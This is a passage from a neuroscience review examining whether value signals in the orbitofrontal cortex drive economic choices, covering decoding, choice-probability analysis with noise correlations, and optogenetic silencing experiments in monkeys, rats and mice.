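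The philosopher Frances Egan objects that Shea's account has an unrecognised pragmatic element. Shea holds that the relevant correlations figure in causal explanations, which hold whether or not anyone is interested in them. If so, decoding alone can't establish what OFC represents, because it doesn't show which correlations explain the animal's success.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) build use into the definition itself. For them, activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, set out four criteria, which they later reworked into *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022). The OFC signal fares differently on each of the four:

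- The activity must correlate with what it represents. Recordings in OFC meet this criterion.
- The activity must affect behaviour. Recordings alone can't show this.
- It must have its causal role exclusively, so that removing it blocks the behaviour it enables. This is a hard standard for OFC to meet if other regions carry usable value signals too.
- It must have a purpose that determines when it is wrong. When the monkeys in the juice task took the less valuable offer, OFC may have misrepresented the values, or later neurons may have misread a correct signal. Only an account of what the signal is for can separate the two.

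Without the fourth criterion, any firing rate would accurately represent something. For example, if a neuron kept firing strongly for a juice the monkey no longer wanted, its firing would misrepresent the juice's current value but accurately represent the number of drops on offer.

### Value, expected outcomes or a map of the task

Even if OFC represents something that other regions use, what it represents may not be value. Barack describes two dominant theories of what OFC represents. According to the value theory, OFC represents how much each option is worth so that the animal can choose. According to the task state theory, which arose in the early 2010s, OFC represents the structure of the task, meaning which situation the animal is in and which could follow. Some of these situations are hidden, so the animal has to infer them from earlier events.

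Interpreting the activity as a prediction of outcomes overlaps with interpreting it as value or as the animal's situation in the task. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that OFC uses its model of the task to predict outcomes, and that value is one thing the model can predict. A neuron that fires more for a picture that signals eight drops of juice than for one that signals two could be tracking how much the animal wants the offer, predicting the amount of juice, or marking which of two situations the animal is in.

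Zhou and colleagues recorded from OFC in rats that encountered 16 odours in four sequences, making 24 task states. The rats sometimes had to remember earlier odours to know whether a response would bring a reward. Value was prominent in single neurons and in the population, but the researchers could also decode the states from activity that they had separated from value. In another task, two alternating sequences had the same rewards at every position. A decoder could distinguish the sequences at every position, even where the odour was also the same.

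These results are good evidence that OFC carries more than value. Zhou and colleagues also take them as evidence that value isn't OFC's ultimate output. But the decoder's dictum is no more reliable for task states than for value, so the rat's brain might not use the state information either. The lookup problem also applies. If each of the 24 states had its own arbitrary pattern of activity, an experimenter could decode value from the patterns even if OFC hadn't computed it. However, value is prominent in single neurons, which suggests that the patterns weren't arbitrary.

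In the juice task, chosen value cells respond to different juices on a common scale. This is better evidence for value, because we would not expect a map that only distinguished the situations to put different juices on one scale. Zhou and colleagues reply that two dimensions of reward are a weak test because single neurons are so variable, and that long training may change how the brain represents the juices. They add that many other studies vary only one dimension, such as the amount, and so probably overestimate how many neurons encode abstract value.

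According to Barack, both theories persist because each begins with a hypothesis about what OFC computes, which determines what evidence seems relevant. Some OFC neurons encode the rule currently in force, which the task state theory predicts but the value theory does not easily explain. When researchers found that animals with OFC damage could still learn which objects brought rewards, Padoa-Schioppa answered that the values used for choosing differ from those used for learning. The task state theory is also hard to reconcile with the finding that monkeys with extensive OFC damage could still follow a strategy that depended on hidden states. Knudsen and Wallis have proposed a partial reconciliation, in which OFC assigns values to task states or updates them.

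### Decoding as a first filter

The best defence of decoding makes a more modest claim for it. If a region contains no information about value, nothing can get that information from it. Suppose value s affects behaviour b only through the response r of one region. Information theory then guarantees that

I(s; b) ≤ I(s; r)

so behaviour can't reflect value any better than the region does. Decoding would then be a sensible first step, which removes some candidates before anyone attempts a difficult intervention. Ritchie and colleagues can accept this, since they object to what researchers infer from decoding rather than to the method.

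The inequality concerns all the information in a region, but an experimenter tests only what one decoder can extract from one kind of recording. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of faces from fMRI signals in the anterior face-selective areas of macaques, although single neurons there carry strong information about it. A decoder may also miss information in the timing of spikes or in a handful of cells. Requiring successful decoding excludes few candidates anyway, since LoFaro and colleagues could decode value from most of the brain, and a failure to decode would be weak grounds for excluding the rest. Testing decoders on new options, and on old options whose value has changed, should exclude more candidates.

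Ritchie and colleagues recommend using a psychological model to connect decoded activity to behaviour. In two studies of how people categorise objects, Carlson and Ritchie measured how far each object's pattern of activity lay from the decoder's boundary between categories. People responded faster to objects whose patterns lay further from this boundary, as models of decision-making predict. A comparable test for value would be whether choices are slower and less consistent when the decoded values of two offers are closer together.

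Errors can also help show whether the brain uses decoded information. In an fMRI study by Williams and colleagues, decoders could recover the category of a shape from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later visual region. When participants answered wrongly, the category information disappeared only in the lateral occipital cortex. This suggests that participants relied on that region, but de-Wit and colleagues ask which part of the brain could combine signals from across the whole region, as the decoder did. A region can also track the information the brain uses, even on errors, when the brain gets that information from somewhere else.

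## Do fluctuations in value signals predict choices?

A monkey offered the same two juices in the same amounts will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. The firing of its neurons also varies from trial to trial, even when the offers are the same. If downstream neurons read value from OFC, then when the neurons that encode the value of juice A happen to fire more than usual, the brain should overestimate that value and the monkey should choose juice A more often.

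Animals usually choose the more valuable option, so when offers vary, any neuron whose activity tracks value will predict choices to some extent, whether or not it influences them. This test avoids that problem by comparing trials with the same offers. The value of the offers can't explain why choices differ between these trials, so something inside the animal must have varied, and the experimenter can test whether the recorded activity varied with it.

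### Choice probability

Neuroscientists first used this test to study vision. Medical Xpress' *New insight on the role of the primate orbitofrontal cortex* describes how William Newsome and his colleagues had macaques judge which way a field of dots was moving. When the dots' overall direction was ambiguous, the monkeys' answers varied from trial to trial. In the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area that specialises in motion, a neuron that preferred rightward motion, for example, tended to fire slightly more on trials when the monkey answered "right". Together with experiments that stimulated MT electrically, this finding persuaded many researchers that MT neurons drive the judgement.

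Choice probability (CP) measures how well fluctuations in one neuron's activity predict the animal's choice when the options are the same. An observer compares two trials that ended in different choices and guesses that the animal chose the neuron's preferred option on the trial with more spikes. CP is the proportion of all such pairs for which the guess is right, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a neuron fired 6, 8 and 10 spikes on three trials when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction, and 4, 6 and 8 spikes on three trials when it chose the other direction. There are nine ways to pair a trial from the first group with one from the second. Guessing that the trial with more spikes was the one with the preferred choice is right for six pairs and wrong for one, and the other two are tied. Each tie counts as half, so the choice probability (CP) is 7/9, or 0.78. A CP of 0.5 means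 that the neuron's activity does not help predict the choice, and a CP of 1 means that it always predicts the choice correctly. A CP below 0.5 means that the neuron tends to fire less when the monkey chooses the neuron's preferred direction.

### Noise correlation and influence

A neuron can predict a choice without influencing it. Neurons have noise correlations, meaning that they share some of their variation even when the conditions stay the same, so a neuron with no influence can vary along with neurons that do influence the choice. Choice probability (CP) therefore does not by itself measure how much a neuron influences the choice.

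Ralf Haefner and colleagues worked out the relationship in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* (2013). In their model, a later neuron adds up the activity of a population, giving each neuron k a readout weight βk. The animal chooses one option if the sum passes a threshold and the other if it doesn't. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the animal makes both choices equally often, then

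CPk = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan(ζk / √(2 − ζk²))

ζk = (Cβ)k / √(Ckk βᵀCβ)

Here C is the noise covariance matrix, a table of how much each neuron's firing varies and how much each pair of neurons varies together. Ckk is the variance of neuron k's firing, and βᵀCβ is the variance of the weighted sum. ζk is the correlation between neuron k's firing and the weighted sum across trials with the same options.

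Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.5, and the later neuron receives input only from the first, so that β = (1, 0). Then Cβ = (1, 0.5) and βᵀCβ = 1, so ζ is 1 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second. The first neuron therefore has a CP of 1, and the second has a CP of 1/2 + (2/π) arctan(0.5/√1.75), or about 0.73, although it has no influence on the choice.

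A neuron can also influence choices without predicting them. If β = (1, −0.5), then Cβ = (0.75, 0), and the second neuron has a CP of exactly 0.5. The weighted sum subtracts half of the second neuron's activity, which cancels some of the first neuron's noise and reduces the variance of the sum from 1 to 0.75.

In a large population, choice probabilities (CPs) depend heavily on noise correlations. If a choice depended equally on 10,000 neurons with independent noise, each neuron's CP would be only 0.5045, which is very hard to detect. *A note on choice and detect probabilities in the presence of choice bias* (Haefner, 2015) considers a decision that compares the average activity of two large pools of neurons, one for each option. CP depends on how much stronger the noise correlations are within a pool than between the pools. A difference of 0.1 gives a CP of about 0.60, and a difference of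 0.01 gives about 0.53. If there is no difference, the comparison cancels the shared noise and CP falls to 0.5.

CP also rises as choices become more lopsided. By Haefner's formula, a neuron with a CP of 0.60 when the animal chooses both options equally often would have a CP of about 0.62 when the animal chooses one of them 90% of the time. Experimenters should correct for this before combining data across offers that split the animal's choices differently.

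Since noise correlations affect CPs so much, we might learn nothing from CPs about how the brain reads out a population. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis investigated this in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* by simulating 1,000 neurons that signal which way an animal is heading. In one model, the decision depended on only 500 of the neurons, but the other 500 still had CPs different from 0.5 if they shared noise with the first 500.

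Gu and colleagues then compared their models with recordings from MSTd, an area whose neurons respond to both visual motion and signals from the inner ear's balance organs. "Opposite" cells in this area prefer one heading when the monkey sees motion and the opposite heading when it feels motion. These cells' CPs tended to be above 0.5 when the monkey judged its heading by feel and below 0.5 when it judged by sight. We would expect this if the brain always interpreted the cells according to the heading they prefer by feel. Noise correlations alone could produce a roughly similar pattern, but a model with selective readout matched the recordings and the monkeys' behaviour better. Experimenters can therefore learn about readout from CPs, but only if they know the noise correlations.

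### Weak links in single OFC neurons

In OFC, the equivalent test uses pairs of offers between which the monkey is nearly indifferent. In *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (2013), Padoa-Schioppa reported that these choices did not reflect fluctuations in the activity of offer value cells. They did correlate with the activity of chosen juice cells before the offers appeared. Because that activity precedes the choice, it can't be feedback from it, but it may carry over from the previous choice. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, this activity depends partly on the previous trial's outcome and correlates with the monkeys' tendency to repeat their previous choice.

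The result posed a problem for the theory that monkeys choose by comparing the activity of offer value cells. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa offered an explanation in *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions* (2015). They found that individual OFC neurons were about as variable as neurons elsewhere in the cortex, but that their noise correlations were considerably weaker than is typical in sensory areas. With correlations this weak, Haefner's equation predicts small CPs even if offer value cells determine every choice.

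Conen and Padoa-Schioppa simulated a population of offer value cells using the correlations they had measured. With a plausible readout, the simulation reproduced the small choice probabilities (CPs) in the recordings. They conclude that the results support the hypothesis that economic decisions depend primarily on offer value cells.

Their analysis counters the objection that the CPs are too small for offer value cells to matter. It is weaker evidence that these cells influence choices, because the simulation assumes that choices depend on a weighted sum of them. Offer value cells would also have small CPs if they had no influence on choices but shared a little noise with neurons that did. In the earlier example with β = (1, 0), lowering the noise correlation from 0.5 to 0.05 gives the neuron with no influence a CP of 0.52.

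### Estimating value from many neurons at once

A population of neurons can predict choices well even if each neuron predicts them weakly. Suppose chance changes in the brain's estimate of value determine the choice. Each of 24 neurons carries these changes, plus independent noise with 24 times their variance. Any two neurons then have a noise correlation of 0.04, and each neuron has a choice probability (CP) of 0.59. Averaging the 24 neurons preserves the shared changes and reduces the variance of the independent noise to equal theirs, so the average has a CP of 0.83.

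*How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, a 2024 review, distinguishes two ways to look for such a link. Researchers can predict behaviour directly from a neural population's activity, or they can take a more sophisticated approach and first decode a quantity that they think matters for behaviour, then test whether it predicts behaviour. In one experiment, researchers decoded uncertainty about a stimulus from fluctuations in neural activity and found that the decoded uncertainty predicted shifts in the subject's criterion for deciding. The second approach is a better test of value, because a decoder trained directly on choices can use any signal that accompanies them.

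Vincent McGinty and Shira Lupkin took the second approach in OFC in 2023. Their macaques chose between two pictures, each worth between one and five drops of juice. The most important trials offered two different pictures of equal value, because the monkeys' choices varied on those trials. The researchers recorded dozens of neurons at once and weighted each by its sensitivity to value. They then added up the weighted activity on each trial to get a single estimate of value.

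Single neurons' activity was only weakly related to the monkeys' choices on these trials, as in earlier studies, but Medical Xpress reports that the population estimate was clearly related to them. Some of the variation that a value decoder would treat as error was therefore correlated with the monkey's choice, which good decoding across different offers could not have shown.

However, a monkey might have a lasting preference for one of two pictures worth the same amount, and OFC neurons might respond more strongly to that picture every time. The population estimate would then predict choices on equal-value trials even without chance fluctuations in value. Comparing trials that offer the same two pictures would address this.

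McGinty and Lupkin also looked for patterns of activity associated with choice independently of value, and found that these partly overlapped with the value patterns. McGinty concludes that some choice-related activity in OFC can be attributed to value, while some is unrelated to the number of drops and might reflect other things that matter to the monkey, such as the probability of a reward.

Because the value and choice patterns overlap, a choice signal also shifts the decoded value, even if the brain's own estimate of value hasn't changed. A link between decoded value and choice could therefore come partly from a decision the monkey had already made.

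### Predicting choices for a brain-machine interface

A brain-machine interface uses brain activity to control a device, such as a robotic limb. Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025), in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, investigated whether an interface could use value signals to infer what its user wants. They analysed 23 sessions from the same experiment, averaging about 28 neurons each. The monkey had to look directly at each picture to identify it. They used an artificial neural network to predict the monkey's choice from neural activity between 200 milliseconds before and 400 milliseconds after the monkey looked at the second picture.

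On trials left out of training, the network predicted the monkey's choice correctly more than 70% of the time on average. It also beat chance when the two pictures were worth the same, which the researchers take to mean that it detected trial-to-trial changes in the monkey's subjective value. A lasting preference for particular pictures could produce the same result. When one picture was worth much more than the other, the monkeys chose it nearly every time, but the network's predictions were still far from perfect. The monkeys may have relied on signals from other regions, or 28 neurons may be too small a sample.

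Rouse and colleagues trained the network to predict choices, so it could have used choice signals as well as value signals. They could decode the values of both pictures from the network's internal activity, and concluded that it predicts choices by extracting those values. This inference has the same weakness as concluding that a monkey uses value because an experimenter can decode value from its OFC.

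Another version of the network predicted choices by first forecasting how the neural activity would develop. Forecasting helped only when the researchers also gave the network information about which pictures the monkey was seeing. With that information, its predictions became accurate about 300 milliseconds sooner. The early predictions are therefore not evidence that early OFC activity determines the choice.

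An interface would work just as well with a copy of a decision made elsewhere in the brain as with a signal that causes choices, as long as the copy was accurate and arrived soon enough. Its success would therefore not show whether OFC activity causes choices.

### Value signals that change during a choice

A single value estimate for each trial may hide changes within the trial. Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, tracked OFC activity from moment to moment during individual choices and found that it alternated between states associated with the value of each option.

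In *Value dynamics affect choice preparation during decision-making*, Balewski, Elston and colleagues (2023) found the same alternation and investigated how it might affect actions. Two monkeys learned 16 pictures that stood for different amounts and probabilities of juice. They chose between two pictures by moving a lever left or right, and picked the better option on more than 90% of trials. The researchers recorded from OFC and from the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), which is more strongly connected than OFC to the areas that control movement.

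A decoder estimated which picture's value the OFC population represented at each moment. States for the picture the monkey went on to choose were more frequent and lasted longer than states for the other picture. The monkey also responded faster when the OFC represented the chosen picture's value more strongly, and more slowly when it represented the rejected picture's value more strongly.

In the ACC, a signal for the direction of the lever movement built up over about the last 300 milliseconds before the monkey responded. This signal was stronger 100 milliseconds after OFC entered a state for the chosen picture than after it entered a state for the rejected one. Balewski and colleagues compared states from the same trials and at similar times within them, so the difference can't simply reflect easier trials or later moments. When they repeated the analysis with value states in the ACC,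 the difference appeared before the states began. The direction signal therefore followed changes in OFC more closely than changes in the ACC's value signal.

The researchers also detected the effect in some single neurons. Of 184 direction-selective ACC neurons recorded at the same time as OFC, 18 (10%) fired more when the OFC state matched their preferred direction. For example, a neuron that preferred rightward movements fired more when OFC represented the value of the picture on the right. Only two neurons (1%) showed the opposite effect, no more than expected by chance. This imbalance is good evidence that the effect is real, although the effect was too weak to detect in most neurons.

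These results suggest how value signals in the OFC could guide choice. The OFC represents better options more often and for longer, so if the ACC accumulates these signals, it will tend to favour the action that leads to the better option. Experimenters could use closed-loop stimulation, which they time according to ongoing neural activity, to test whether the OFC's alternation between options affects the choice.

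### Where biases in choice arise

Monkeys' choices also vary systematically, and recordings may help identify which stage of the decision is responsible. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa analysed 241 sessions with two monkeys. When the juices were shown in sequence instead of together, the monkeys chose less consistently, favoured the second offer, and favoured their preferred juice more.

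Behaviour alone can't explain these effects. A monkey that favours the second offer may value a juice more when it comes second, or it may value the juice equally in either position but compare the two unfairly. Shi and colleagues looked for correlates of each effect in the three groups of OFC neurons:

- Lower consistency went along with weaker signals in offer value cells. These cells used a narrower range of firing rates when the juices came in sequence. Across 109 cells, larger reductions in this range went along with larger drops in choice steepness (η), with a correlation of 0.3.
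- Offer value cells responded to a juice in much the same way whether it came first or second, so the researchers conclude that the bias towards the second offer arose later, when the monkey compared the values. Across sessions, the bias correlated with the activity of chosen value cells (0.2) and of chosen juice cells (0.1).
- The extra bias towards the preferred juice seemed to arise later still. The relative value (ρ) calculated from chosen value cells during sequential offers matched the monkeys' choices when the juices appeared together, not the choices they were making at the time. The bias was stronger in sessions where chosen juice cells had lower CPs around the time of the second offer. The researchers suggest that monkeys that hadn't settled on a choice by then sometimes fell back on the juice they usually preferred.

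If this account is right, the last two biases made the monkeys choose against their own values, since the values the neurons encoded stayed the same while the choices changed. But the correlations are small, and one of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance and one of 0.1 for 1%. They are also correlations across sessions, not across repeated trials with the same offers, so anything that differed between sessions could have affected both the neurons and the choices.

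The argument also assumes that offer value cells supply the values the monkey compares. If the monkey used values from another region, a bias could arise there without affecting offer value cells. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed links between the groups of neurons and the stages of a decision still need confirmation.

### Links that don't require readout

A reliable link with choice is stronger evidence that the brain uses a value signal than successful decoding is. If no other region used the signal, and its noise were independent of noise in the rest of the brain, the neurons carrying it would have choice probabilities (CPs) of 0.5, however well an experimenter could decode value from them. A CP that differs reliably from 0.5 shows that the neurons share some variation with the process that produces the choice, but not how they came to share it.

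The shared variation could come from feedback after the choice. Holding the offers constant doesn't remove this feedback, because the choice still differs between trials. Looking only at activity soon after the offers appear makes feedback less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a decision can begin to form before the animal moves.

Attention could affect both the neurons and the choice. *Orbitofrontal Cortex Value Signals Depend on Fixation Location during Free Viewing* (McGinty, Rangel and Newsome, 2016) reported that OFC neurons signalled how far a monkey's gaze was from a cue almost as strongly as they signalled the cue's value. In some cells, the value signal grew when the monkey looked at the cue. In Balewski and colleagues' experiment, the direction of a monkey's first glance, less than 200 milliseconds into the trial, predicted its lever movement on 82% of trials in one animal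 and 88% in the other. Looking to the right might therefore strengthen the value signal for the right-hand picture in OFC and separately favour a rightward movement in the ACC, even if OFC sent no signals to the ACC.

A third region could also send a fluctuating value signal to both OFC and the neurons that make the choice. OFC activity would then predict choices in the same way as the second neuron in the example with β = (1, 0). Slow drift in a neuron's firing can also produce a false link with choice if the monkey's preference between the juices shifts over the same period. Comparing trials that are close together in time would reduce this risk, but would not remove the effect of a shared input that fluctuates from trial to trial.

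In 2020, *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* still described the existing evidence linking value signals to choices as correlational, before reporting its own stimulation experiments. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) notes that studies of correlations between neurons and behaviour sometimes reach drastically different conclusions from studies that manipulate the neurons. The two-neuron examples show how this can happen. With β = (1, 0), silencing the second neuron would leave every choice unchanged, despite its CP of 0.73. With β = (1, −0.5), the second neuron has a CP of 0.5, but silencing it would raise the variance of the decision noise from 0.75 to 1.

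## What happens to choices when orbitofrontal cortex is silenced?

Silencing the OFC tests its role in choice more directly than tracking its fluctuations, because it shows whether the animal can still choose normally without it. If the OFC supplies the values of the offers, silencing it should make choices less consistent and lower the choice steepness (η). If it supplies only how much the animal likes each juice, while another region tracks the quantities, the animal should start taking whichever offer is larger, and the relative value (ρ) should move towards 1. If neither η nor ρ changes, the animal can make that choice without the OFC.

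Most of these experiments use rats or mice, whose lateral orbital area appears to correspond to the part of monkey OFC where Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found value neurons. Using a technique called optogenetics, researchers inject a virus that makes neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then silence the area for a few seconds at a time by shining light through implanted fibres. Several laboratories have done this while animals chose between foods or juices, with conflicting results.

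### Rats that chose normally

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017) silenced the lateral OFC of rats and found no effect on choices of this kind (*Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*). The same silencing did disrupt the rats' performance on a devaluation test, in which an animal eats its fill of one food and should then respond less to cues for that food.

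Human imaging often finds value signals in the medial OFC, so Gardner, Conroy and colleagues repeated the experiment there in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018). Six rats chose between pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. Each of two touchscreens showed a symbol whose shape stood for the flavour and whose number of segments stood for the number of pellets. On half of the trials, light silenced the medial OFC from the start of the trial until the rat touched a screen. On control days, the rats wore a cable that blocked the light.

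Across 50 sessions, the mean relative value was 1.65 whether the light was on or off, and the experiment could have detected a shift of about 10%. The spread of the choice curve, which is the inverse of its steepness, changed by about 1%. The rats' preferences were also about as consistent across pairs of pellets with the medial OFC silenced as without. Consistency here means that if a rat treats one pellet of A as worth two of B, and one of B as worth 1.5 of C, it should treat one of A as worth three of C.

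A null result means little unless the silencing worked. In brain slices from three rats, light reduced the firing of medial OFC neurons that had the light-sensitive protein. Silencing the area in four live rats also made them give up sooner when each pellet required more lever presses than the last.

Gardner and colleagues conclude that neither part of the OFC is a bottleneck for value, and that several circuits can support a choice in parallel. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that the rats knew the options so well that their decisions had become relatively automatic.

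### Mice and rats that chose worse

Kuwabara and colleagues got the opposite result in mice choosing between water and sugar water, with odours signalling the options. They silenced the lateral orbital area by exciting inhibitory neurons with light, which suppressed the neurons around them. The light came on with the odours and stayed on until a second after they ended.

In all seven experimental mice, silencing lowered choice steepness and made the relative value vary more from session to session. The light had no detectable effect in three control mice whose neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein. Silencing also increased side biases in five of the seven mice, and in five it strengthened the influence of the juice chosen on the previous trial. Kuwabara and colleagues suggest that mice fall back on stereotyped behaviour when they can't compare values.

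The fall in steepness could account for much of the variation in relative value, so the erratic values don't show that silencing changed what either juice was worth to the mice. Because ρ = exp(−a0/a1), chance variation in a0 changes the estimate of ρ more when the steepness, a1, is low. Suppose that a0 = −1 and a1 = 1.2, so that ρ is 2.3. If chance moves a0 up or down by as much as 0.3, ρ will fall between 1.8 and 3.0. If silencing divides both parameters by four, ρ is still 2.3, but the same chance variation in a0 could put it anywhere between 0.85 and 6.3.

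The silencing may also have impaired the mice's sense of smell. In the five mice injected with the virus, it had spread beyond its target. Kuwabara and colleagues measured the infection in 12 brain areas and found that larger infections went with larger deficits only in the lateral orbital area. But five mice are very few for comparing 12 areas, and the researchers accept that silencing olfactory regions may have contributed. The mice also licked slightly less under the light, though sessions with a larger drop in licking didn't have a larger drop in steepness.

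*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in rats that chose between pictures, so smell can't explain it. The direction of the stripes in each picture, vertical or horizontal, stood for blackcurrant- or lemon-flavoured water, and the size of the picture stood for the amount. In 12 rats, silencing the ventrolateral OFC while the pictures were on screen flattened the choice curve and slowed the easy choices. The rats' preferences between the flavours also became unrelated to their usual ones. During silencing, the rats still responded faster for larger rewards when the task involved no choice, so they could evidently see the pictures and remember what they meant.

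Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, which receives input from the OFC, also flattened the choice curve but left flavour preferences intact. Silencing only the OFC's projection to this part of the striatum had the same effect. This projection may carry information about amounts, or about the choice itself, while flavour preferences depend on other connections. Silencing the prelimbic cortex or the mediodorsal thalamus had no detectable effect on choices.

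An animal might choose less consistently because it can't hold back hasty responses, even if it still has access to value. *Optogenetic Inhibition of the Orbitofrontal Cortex Disrupts Inhibitory Control during Stop-Change Performance* (2024) reports that disrupting excitatory neurons in the OFC also makes rats worse at inhibiting inappropriate actions. In the experiment by Gore and colleagues, however, the rats became slower on easy choices, which we wouldn't expect if they were responding hastily.

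### New values and new pairs

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019) then investigated whether rats need the OFC when a choice depends on new information, in *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex*. They measured 13 rats' relative values for pairs of pellets. The next day, they let each rat eat one kind of pellet freely before testing the rat again.

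In control sessions, the effect of the meal depended on which pellet the rat preferred. Rats usually valued the pellet they had eaten less if it was the one they liked less (10 of 11 sessions) and more if it was their favourite (9 of 13), as if eating it had made them want more. When light silenced the lateral OFC during each choice, the relative values shifted by similar amounts, but the direction of the shift no longer depended on the rat's preference. Silencing didn't affect the steepness.

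The light came on only while the rats were choosing, after the meal. The OFC therefore seems to help rats apply a new value when they choose, in addition to any part it plays in forming that value. The evidence is only moderately strong, since a direct comparison of silenced and control sessions gave a p-value of 0.043.

Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, distinguished two kinds of novel offer. One kind combined familiar pellets in new amounts, such as three of one pellet against six of another, when the rat had already chosen between those two pellets. The rats handled these offers as consistently as familiar ones, which rules out memorised responses to each pair of pictures. Silencing the lateral OFC had no detectable effect on these choices.

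Other sessions paired two kinds of pellet that the rats knew well but had never chosen between. Control rats' preferences shifted during roughly the first 44 trials, then settled close to where they would be the next day. With the lateral OFC silenced, the rats' relative values and steepness stayed further from the next day's levels. Silencing the medial OFC had no detectable effect. After the rats had spent two more days with a pair, silencing the lateral OFC no longer had a detectable effect either.

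Gardner and colleagues conclude that rats use an internal model of how goods compare, and that they need the lateral OFC to extend or revise the model but not to use it. If so, the value signals that experimenters record in the OFC during thousands of familiar choices might have little influence on those choices, but they would matter when something changed.

### A task that separates learning from choosing

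Animals use values both to choose and to learn. In most experiments, they learn about the option they just chose, so a neuron whose activity tracks that option's value could contribute to either process.

Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, used a two-step task to tell these uses apart. A rat first poked its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice port made a left outcome port available 80% of the time and a right outcome port 20% of the time, and the other did the reverse. A sound indicated which outcome port was available, and the rat had to go there for a chance of water. At any time, one outcome port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped unpredictably.

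The rat chooses between choice ports but learns about outcome ports. In the researchers' model, it learns a value V for each outcome port from its recent rewards, then calculates a value Q for each choice port:

Q(c) = Σ P(o|c) V(o)

Here P(o|c) is the probability that choice port c leads to outcome port o, and the sum runs over both outcome ports. Suppose V is 0.7 for the left outcome port and 0.3 for the right. The choice port that usually leads left has a value of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the other has a value of 0.38. If the rat picks the better choice port but ends up at the right outcome port, the port it chose has a value of 0.62 and the port it is about to learn about has a value of 0.3. Because these values differ, an experimenter can test which one a neuron's activity tracks.

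The model describes a planning strategy that fitted the rats' behaviour well. After finding water following an uncommon transition, a rat that simply repeats rewarded actions would return to the same choice port. A rat that plans should switch, because the other choice port is more likely to lead back to the water. The researchers summarised such patterns in a planning index, which was large and positive in every rat.

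The researchers recorded 477 units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons, from the left OFC of six rats. When the rat entered the outcome port, the firing of 170 units (36%) varied with that port's value, after the analysis accounted for the reward, the choice and other variables. Far fewer units varied with the values that matter for choosing. At most 34 (7%) varied with the difference in value between the choice ports, and 61 (13%) varied with the value of the chosen port. They set their significance thresholds by shifting the trial labels along the session, which preserves slow trends and makes drift a less likely explanation.

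Even at its peak, outcome value explained only 0.82% of the variance in the population's firing that the other variables left unexplained. Neither of the choice-related values explained more than 0.29%. Their signals were still detectable, so the recordings alone couldn't rule out a small role in choosing.

### Which past outcomes lose their influence

Miller and colleagues then used light to silence the OFC on both sides in nine rats, over 577 sessions. The light was on around the outcome on some trials, from the end of the outcome until the next choice on others, and throughout both periods on others. Silencing at the outcome or throughout both periods reduced the planning index on the next trial. Silencing only in the choice period had no detectable effect, and the difference between this and silencing at the outcome was significant. Four rats without the light-sensitive protein showed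 no effect of the light.

Timing alone can't settle what the OFC was doing, since a rat might decide on its next choice while still at the outcome port. The researchers therefore looked at which past outcomes lost their influence on the next choice. They rewrote the learning rule for the visited outcome port so that they could weaken the old value and the new reward separately:

V ← α_value V + α_reward R + (1 − α_value − α_reward) E[V]

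R is again 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and E[V] is the average reward from random choices. Suppose a rat visits the same port three times in a row, with α_value = 0.6 and α_reward = 0.4. The latest outcome has a weight of 0.4 in the new value. The outcome before it has a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because it contributes only through the old value, and the one before that has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.14. The table shows how strongly each outcome affects the next choice if silencing on the latest trial halves one part of the process.

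| What silencing halves | Latest outcome | One trial earlier | Two trials earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Use of value in choosing | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Use of the reward in learning | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Use of the old value in learning | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The results matched the last row. Silencing the OFC at the outcome did not significantly change the influence of that trial's outcome (p = 0.2), but it weakened the influence of the outcomes of the two previous trials (p = 0.004 and p = 0.02). Miller and colleagues conclude that the OFC supplies expected values to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

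This finding is more informative than an ordinary silencing result because the deficit resembles the loss of one particular signal. It doesn't resemble the loss of another strong signal in the OFC, which reflected whether the rat had received water. But the argument depends on the model and on a null result for the latest outcome. With nine rats, the experiment could have missed a small effect there.

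More recent experiments also link the OFC to learning. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), researchers taught animals that a cue predicted a reward, then presented the cue without the reward until the animals stopped responding. When the reward returned, silencing the OFC with light for five seconds after each delivery slowed relearning. The researchers measured licking in anticipation of the reward, when the light was off, so the light can't have disrupted the licking directly. *Dynamics of mesoscale brain network during visual discrimination learning* (2026) reports that silencing the OFC during training impaired mice's learning of a visual task.

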